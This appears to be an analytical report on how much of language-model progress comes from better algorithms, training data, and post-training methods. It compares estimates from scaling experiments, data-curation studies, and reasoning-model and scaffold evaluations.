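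Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage disappears beyond a certain model size, but they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues let the amount of training text grow with the compute budget and found that the advantage increases with scale. Their fitted curves give a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10²⁵.

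Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and also found a gain that grows with computation, but a smaller one. They think Clark and colleagues reached a misleading result because the fixed dataset left their mixture-of-experts networks undertrained, since such networks do best with fewer active parameters and more text. They attribute Krajewski and colleagues' high figures partly to using the same training settings at every budget, and partly to a design that activated a smaller share of the experts.

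Tian and colleagues also tested their extrapolation, which is rare in this literature. From experiments at up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the first model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the second.

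The gain grows slowly, however. In the fit by Krajewski and colleagues, it roughly doubles over five orders of magnitude, which implies an exponent of about 0.06, compared with 0.28 for the switch from the LSTM. Theory allows for almost no growth in some cases. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out when adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged.

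Some methods look harmful in small models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One was multi-query attention, which saves memory by having the parallel parts of the attention step share one stored record of the earlier tokens. Its training gain was 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger, where 0.67 means that a third of the computation was wasted. The gain from sparse attention, which lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.96. Sanderson and colleagues classify both methods as compute-dependent. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only two sizes, neither method's gain exceeded one, and the runs lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

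Multi-query attention mainly helps after training. In the original 2019 tests, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but hardly changed training speed, so a measure based on training computation would show no gain. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that people first tried the method mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious until models grew.

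Sanderson and colleagues also tested three methods that they call compute-independent because each helps or does no harm at both model sizes: layer normalization, rotary encoding, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. Their combined gain was 3.5 in the smaller model but 1.8 in the larger, which was roughly twice the size.

The gains from new optimizers also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including several whose inventors had claimed they were twice as fast. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

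| Change | Gain at the smaller scale | Gain at the larger scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 77 (computation of 2017) | 352 (computation of 2023) | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated |
| Ordinary Transformer to mixture of experts | 20 (10²⁰ FLOP) | over 40 (beyond 10²⁵ FLOP) | Krajewski and colleagues, fitted |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 (50 million parameters) | 0.93 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues, measured |
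| Three "compute-independent" methods | 3.5 (50 million) | 1.8 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues, measured |
| Best new optimizers | 1.4 (0.1 billion) | 1.1 (1.2 billion) | Wen and colleagues, measured |

### A wrong scaling rule that lasted until 2022

The rule that Chinchilla replaced also came from small experiments. In their 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computation should go into making the model larger. Under their rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is the training computation, compared with C^0.50 under Chinchilla's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

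At large budgets the two rules give very different model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP this gives about 810 billion parameters, which leaves enough computation for only 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had less than a tenth as many parameters and trained on more than ten times as much text. The choice of rule hardly matters near 10²⁰ FLOP, where people could most easily have checked for the mistake.

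Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its errors one at a time, in more than 900 training runs. On one dataset, their exponent started at 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is roughly a tenth of the total in larger models but most of it in the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's team had also used a fixed warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises. It was so long that small models needed extra training text to get past it. Matching the warm-up to the size of the model lowered the exponent to 0.60. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size lowered it to 0.50, Chinchilla's value.

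All of these errors distorted the results most for small models, which tilted the fitted line. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used simulations to reach a similar diagnosis, blaming the small scale of the experiments combined with a parameter count that left some parameters out.

Porian and colleagues recovered the right exponent even though their largest budget was 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. A lack of compute therefore doesn't fully explain why the error went uncorrected for two years. Careful tuning at every size would have been enough to correct it, although Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing what the answer should be.

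### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small models to large ones. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted about the earlier version, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The result is very sensitive to the slopes. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, would give a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Statistical error in the fits is much smaller than that. Gundlach and colleagues expect more error from tuning, the dataset and their assumption about the loss that no computation can remove.

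Tuning matters because a weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Wen and colleagues showed that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe doubles the training speed of a model with 100 million parameters, and that many claimed twofold gains reflect poor tuning of the baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's slope.

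*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss with the same computation. Its design differs from the LSTM available in 2012, so this result doesn't contradict the factor of 352. But it suggests that the gain came from replacing one particular recurrent network, and that recurrent designs could still be improved.

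Gundlach and colleagues also did not vary the data or anything after pretraining in their experiments, and they counted no innovation later than 2023. Ho points out that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

### What a small test can hide

Testing an idea at two sizes is an unreliable way to detect a gain that grows with scale. In the example with exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, a tenfold increase in computation changes the gain by a factor of only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. Wen and colleagues got a twofold difference from a single badly chosen setting, so poor tuning could hide such a trend or create a false one.

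Researchers disagree about how often small tests mislead them. Josephson argues that the most valuable advances need a lot of computation to develop and check, which favours laboratories that have it. Tom Davidson, who introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now takes dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which may be large enough to reveal the trend. The work of Porian and colleagues supports Davidson, at least on slopes, because they found the right slope with modest budgets. But small experiments can't measure the slope of a method that doesn't work at all below some larger size.

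Forethought suggests thinking of each level of computation as having its own pool of ideas, which becomes available when budgets reach that level. If so, past progress at fixed computation is weak evidence of the headroom at 10²⁷ FLOP or beyond, which could be larger or smaller than the record suggests. Growing budgets also make the ideas easier to find. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very poor version would beat the LSTM by a wide margin at current budgets, so somebody would probably notice. If budgets stopped growing, some of the headroom would stay out of reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated research, whose better algorithms might be unusable until there is enough computation to run them.

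The experiments suggest that algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 were about 3.5 orders of magnitude at the largest budgets, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 4.6, and less than two in very small runs. There is fairly good evidence that the largest gains grew with scale, but the estimated total depends on an extrapolation that nobody has tested with large LSTMs.

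## Separating better data from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training text, and instead used a factor of three from other work. Several researchers think better data accounts for a much larger share of the gains, and that "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for most of them.

Separating data gains from algorithmic gains matters for estimating headroom because good text can run out. Developers pick much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a version with 240 trillion tokens, of which one well-known filter keeps about 3.8 trillion. By Chinchilla's rule, a model that reads those 3.8 trillion tokens once should have 190 billion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 190 billion × 3.8 trillion, or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues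 put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which by the same rule call for about 41 trillion tokens. A developer at that scale has to accept worse pages, repeat the good ones or make new text. New methods have no such visible limit. If most past gains came from choosing the best pages in a fixed archive, extrapolating the past rate would overestimate the remaining headroom.

### Seven years of recipes, seven years of text

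Patel and Han tested this directly in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe (a network design with its optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far larger scrapes and much more sophisticated filtering.

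They trained combinations of the two from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and searched at each budget for the best split between parameters and tokens. Because the training text varied, comparing losses would have been unfair, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× (1.51× per year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× per year). On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

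Going from the oldest recipe and dataset to the newest gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The two gains therefore overlap a good deal when measured in computation, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Their evidence is that, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds one fixed amount for each recipe and one for each dataset explains 88% of the variance in test scores across the 49 combinations, with one run for each. But test scores can add in this way even if the savings in computation don't multiply.

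The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think little of that material helps with easy questions in everyday English, so "better data" here partly means better for this test. They also think the figures for recipes are less certain than their error bars suggest, because results depend heavily on the learning rate, which they could only partly tune.

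Size is the larger problem, because their biggest run used a fifty-millionth of the computation used in today's largest runs. A test that small doesn't measure how much the newer recipes help large runs, and it may also overstate the gains from better data. Patel and Han expect those gains to shrink in bigger models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

### Coaching for the exam

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) proposed much the same experiment a year earlier and predicted that the datasets would matter more. It compares Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) with Llama 2 (Meta, 2023). The two models have practically identical designs and training setups, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written to resemble the questions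 used to test models.

Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child drilled for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Spending on data supports the same view. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge can tell, most of it came from large AI laboratories. Millidge admits that the case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and sees signs that new methods, especially reinforcement learning, have begun to contribute more.

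*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures the effect of choosing training data to match the tests. The researchers, most of them at Apple, ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from ten standard tests, kept the top tenth, and trained more than 500 models. Compared with training on unfiltered text, using the selected pages improved results as much as 4.7 times the computation would have on average, with a figure of 10.4 on easy science questions and 1.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to. But on 39 other tests, the model trained on the selected pages averaged 44.2, while one trained on pages chosen by an older general-purpose filter averaged 46.3. Some of the progress in data that benchmarks measure therefore applies to a narrower range of tasks than the scores suggest.

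Better data may also explain part of the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. Byrnes argues that better training text only slightly lowers the loss on a fixed corpus, so it should contribute little to the threefold yearly rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

Some gains can't be credited to data or algorithms alone. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs both a method and a set of problems, and that the problems would have been useless before somebody invented the method. The same reader would count synthetic text as an algorithmic gain, because algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned Go from games it played against itself. For an estimate of headroom, the label matters less than whether developers can produce more of the data, as they can with Go games but not with web text from 2019.

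### The price of matching GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000. Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost ratio is 589, which Byrnes rounds to 600 and tentatively splits into four parts.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
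|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.78 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 0.70 |
| Optimizations for particular chips and setups | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Better data | 8 | 0.90 |
| Product | 600 | 2.78 |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit that total, so the match doesn't confirm any of them. Only the hardware figure has an outside basis. Chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, which compounds to a factor of 6.3 over seven years. The other three factors multiply to a software gain of 100 over the same period, or 1.9 times a year. Data is the largest single factor, but it accounts for a little less than half of the software gain on a logarithmic scale.

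Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), interprets the GPT-2 replications differently. By Karpathy's account, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, processed about 100 billion tokens because OpenAI trained it on the same text roughly ten times. Karpathy's 2024 replication matched its score on HellaSwag, a test that involves choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The replication therefore needed three to four times fewer tokens. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was about tenfold.

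Much of this saving came from reading more text once instead of rereading the same text, and from a better balance between model size and tokens. OpenAI could have made these changes in 2019 without better text. In Gundlach's words, "it is not the data, but how you use it". With the amount of text held fixed, better quality gave a saving of perhaps 2 to 4 times. Better quality and better use together gave 10 times or more at some scales. These figures are rough, since other sources put the number of passes over the text anywhere from 12 to 100, and FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble the HellaSwag benchmark. For specialized tests such as FrontierMath, Gundlach is more sympathetic to the view that data accounted for most of the gains.

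Patel and Han's experiment answers part of this objection. By Chinchilla's rule, their largest run needed only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so repeated reading probably explains little of their factor of 12. Some of the remaining difference may arise because their estimate covers an extra year of data and ten tests instead of one.

### Why distillation helps followers more than leaders

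Distillation can look like an enormous gain in efficiency because researchers usually count only the student's training computation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation, an apparent gain of about 33-fold. But a developer who starts with neither model must also train the teacher, which brings the total to 1.03 times the teacher's computation.

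A developer can save pretraining computation by training a model on the outputs of someone else's teacher model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after they learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, they matched ordinary models pretrained with several times more computation. On a mathematics benchmark, they matched models pretrained with at least hundreds of times more. The evidence across a broad range of tests is patchier and suggests a saving of several times. Small students also perform much worse than their teacher. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

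Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computation several times smaller but does not close it. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

One of Byrnes's readers argued that distillation is a one-time gain, after which student models improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that a stronger teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Both can be right, because the cost falls as long as somebody pays to train stronger teachers, which distillation alone doesn't produce.

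Distillation may be contributing less to new models. Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that developers use a teacher model's outputs mainly early in post-training, to start the student reasoning step by step. A long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and it now supplies more of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

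### Filtering at larger budgets

Filtering out low-quality pages saves computation, but a strict filter leaves too few pages for a large training run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off for models trained on images and captions. The best examples are scarce and quickly lose value when repeated, so how strict the filter should be depends on the compute budget.

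The benchmark-matching study found the same pattern in language models. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. Its fitted formula for the percentage, 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than current frontier runs use. This is a large extrapolation, since the runs behind the formula stopped at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in the best threshold after allowing for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement.

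Mohri and colleagues went further and tested raw Common Crawl. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do so. The large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

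Larger samples needed more computation before raw text gave better results than filtered text. Extrapolating this trend to all 240 trillion tokens puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest current runs. Filtering the raw web therefore still helps, and should keep helping for years. The much lower figure from the benchmark-matching formula applies to a pool that others had already cleaned, so keeping everything in that pool does not mean training on the raw web.

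Both extrapolations imply that the advantage of strict filtering shrinks with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows. The factor of 12 at 10¹⁹ FLOP may therefore overstate the benefit of the same curation in a frontier run.

### Text written by models

Developers can also use a model to write more training text. Nemotron-CC, a public dataset with 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a model wrote by rephrasing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) varied the prompt, the writing model and the source text separately, then used the best combination to generate 486 billion tokens. Both amounts of generated text are small compared with the 41 trillion tokens that a frontier run needs.

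It is less clear whether adding more rewritten text keeps improving models. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on up to 700 million synthetic tokens, all derived from the documents of one reading test. The gains levelled off for every existing method it compared, even when a stronger model did the writing. The model learned more per token from question-and-answer pairs than from rewritten documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes SynthLLM, a system that extracts concepts from documents and recombines them. The gains from its text follow a predictable scaling law but taper off earlier than in ordinary pretraining.

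*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Performance kept improving on a fixed stock of real documents when the writing model was rewarded for text that the model in training could still learn from. But rewriting can't supply facts that neither the document nor the writing model contains, so it makes the stock go further without removing the limit. Patel and Han left synthetic text out of their experiment. They note that if it helps little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

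Since 2019, better data has made small training runs between 2 times (Gundlach) and 12 times (Patel and Han) more efficient, or 0.3 to 1.1 orders of magnitude. There is fairly good evidence that data mattered about as much as model design at that scale, but estimates of data's share of the gains at the frontier are close to guesses.

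## Counting gains made after pretraining

The experiments on network design and training text stopped at the end of pretraining. Post-training and the software built around a model can raise its scores further, so a tally that leaves them out is too low. These gains are harder to measure, partly because some of the methods use more compute for every answer.

### A survey from 2023

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after pretraining and sorted them into five families. A developer can give the model tools, change the prompt, or build a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and passes information between the calls. A developer can also generate many answers and pick one, or fine-tune the model by training it briefly on extra, specialised examples.

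"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates the compute-equivalent gain of each method without running experiments. The estimates come from published results in which a smaller model with the method beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training computation is then a lower bound on the gain. Step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting is a simple example. The user shows the model a few problems solved with written reasoning, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Google trained several sizes of its PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, so training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. On grade-school math problems, the 62-billion-parameter version with step-by-step prompting did better than the 540-billion-parameter version without it. The gain is therefore at least 540/62, or about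 nine.

Where the papers offered no such pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a curve. For example, developers can use a model called a verifier to score proposed solutions and then submit the best one. Training a verifier on human judgements of every step, instead of on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 percentage points. With verifiers trained on final answers, a model that had used roughly 200 times more pretraining computation scored 20 points higher (72% against 52%). If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more pretraining computation. This estimate depends on that assumption and on two data points.

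The table gives one example from each family, with figures from Davidson and colleagues. The one-time cost is the computation used for fine-tuning, as a share of the computation used for the original training.

| Family | Example | Gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
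| Prompts | Step-by-step prompting of PaLM | about 9 on grade-school mathematics | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolds | LATS, which lets GPT-3.5 write, test and revise programs | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing an answer | A verifier that picks from 100 attempts | over 26 on grade-school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned mathematics and science papers | over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% | unchanged |

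Most of the methods in the survey gained more than fivefold, and some gained more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and the small amounts of computation used for training after pretraining have changed most since then. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining computation in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Partly for that reason, they advised regulators to count only pretraining. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), describes a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 that suggested the company had used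 as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so adding the earlier gain from step-by-step prompting to the gain from reasoning training would count some of the same improvement twice.

### Reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to estimated pretraining computation for OpenAI's GPT models. The curve shows how much pretraining computation an ordinary model would need to match the score of a reasoning model such as o1. Dividing that by the pretraining computation of GPT-4o, the ordinary model o1 was probably built on, gives the gain.

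As a hypothetical example, suppose ten times more pretraining raises a family of models from 50% to 73% on a test. On a standard S-curve, the next factor of ten raises them to 88%, and the one after that to 95%. A reasoning model whose base model scores 50% has a gain of 10 if it scores 73%, and 100 if it scores 88%. Near the top of the scale, an error of a few points in the score can change the gain several-fold.

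The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, for other OpenAI models, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more computation to train than their base models.

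Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so the Anthropic pair can also be used to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed roughly equally, so a total gain of 10 means about 3.2 each (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens.

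Ho and Berg think the gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That holds if the Transformer's gain was 7.2, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, but not if it was 77 or more, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated. The pairings are also guesses. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. And the curve was fitted as if all progress between GPT models came from computation, although some came from better algorithms. This makes pretraining look more effective than it was, so the method may understate the gain from reasoning.

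Reasoning helped on most tests, but about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. Scores on two tests, one of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken, barely changed. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, because checking gives a clear training signal. Benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks, so they probably make the gain look broader than it is.

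### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord doubts that developers can repeat this gain with little computation. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, each of which appears to cover a hundredfold increase in computation. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more computation for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with more for reinforcement learning. The second slope is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times more computation.

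Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total computation while it was a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's illustration, raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation increases the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining computation. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before further scaling would greatly raise the total.

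Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from its charts' horizontal axes and plotted few points. The reply also cites a study in which one reinforcement-learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of another, although at much smaller budgets. If developers could double the slope at the frontier, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold. Ord's calculation is weak evidence about headroom because it holds the training method fixed, and an estimate of headroom has to include gains from better methods.

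Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of it came from better methods and how much from larger budgets.

The gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with the amount of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, because a computer can check every move and small models already play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. Their results fit the formula

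score = f(L) + g · log₁₀(C / C₀),

where L is the loss after pretraining, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to the score. A lower pretraining loss raises f, and g is larger for models that saw more pretraining text. As the total budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

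A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern. Both experiments are far smaller than a frontier run. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning is rather likely to depend on scale, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can strengthen its successes. But nobody has published a clean measurement of how the compute-equivalent gain changes with computation, like the one Gundlach and colleagues made for the Transformer.

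### Whether newer models absorb the gains

Scaffolds gave large gains in 2024, and newer models seem to need them less. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent available at the time on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later began to narrow, but AISI could not tell whether models needed scaffolds less or scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum.

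*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) supports the first explanation. It compared agent setups on machine-learning competitions with human leaderboards, holding the model, hardware and time constant. Letting the model run its own code and inspect the data, instead of only writing a script, had by far the largest effect. Teams of agents added no measurable improvement. On 14 tasks, a single agent earned a medal 55.7% of the time, while three agents that could message each other did so 33.3% of the time.

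Brilliantov and colleagues then tested four elaborate scaffolds that other researchers had published. None beat a single agent with a few simple tools on any of the frontier models. One scaffold did better than the single agent on average with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Their explanation for the frontier results is that developers now train models to use tools, and this training replaces the structure scaffolds used to supply.

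There may be limits to how well a model can absorb a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, a 2026 paper, reports experiments with nested brackets and the puzzle game Sokoban. A model that can carry out every step of a scaffold may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself, possibly because reproducing the scaffold takes a larger model than running its steps.

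Some models still have large, cheap gains available. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents $500 of computing services per benchmark to improve a given model by fine-tuning it and changing its scaffold. The most successful agent raised the model's score from 17.7% to 50.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.7% to 97.8% on AIME. In a separate test with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the scaffold alone raised the score on a set of command-line tasks from 30.3% to 40.8%. The agents could train on the outputs of frontier models, so part of the larger gains may be distillation. They also tuned a separate system for each benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about general ability.

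### Where the conversion breaks down

A compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the test used to measure it. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900-fold when human judges compared its answers with those of other models. The gain was over 130-fold on some standard language tests, and there was none on many others. Davidson and colleagues call the highest figure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to please such judges.

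The older model can also make a gain look too large. PaLM's largest version had seen too little text for its size, so it was easy to beat. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step prompting with a different series of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, most of them less mathematical than the originals. On an eighth, a set of algebra problems, they got 0.05, even though the prompting had raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points. Without the prompting, the largest model did worse than a smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped down instead of up.

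Gains from different methods don't multiply reliably either. Davidson and colleagues fitted curves for PaLM after fine-tuning it on cleaned mathematics papers, and again after adding a majority vote, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Adding the vote raised the fitted gain from 1,700 to 1.2 million on one test of hard mathematics, a factor of about 700, but only from 5 to 6 on grade-school problems, a factor of 1.2. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, and expect the gains from methods that help with the same task to overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for parts of the Transformer.

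The ratio also leaves out the computation needed to run the model. When a version of DeepMind's program-writing system AlphaCode made 1,000 times as many attempts per problem, it beat a version trained with about 100 times more computation. This helps someone who needs a few hard problems solved, but it would take too much computation to be worthwhile for a service with millions of users.

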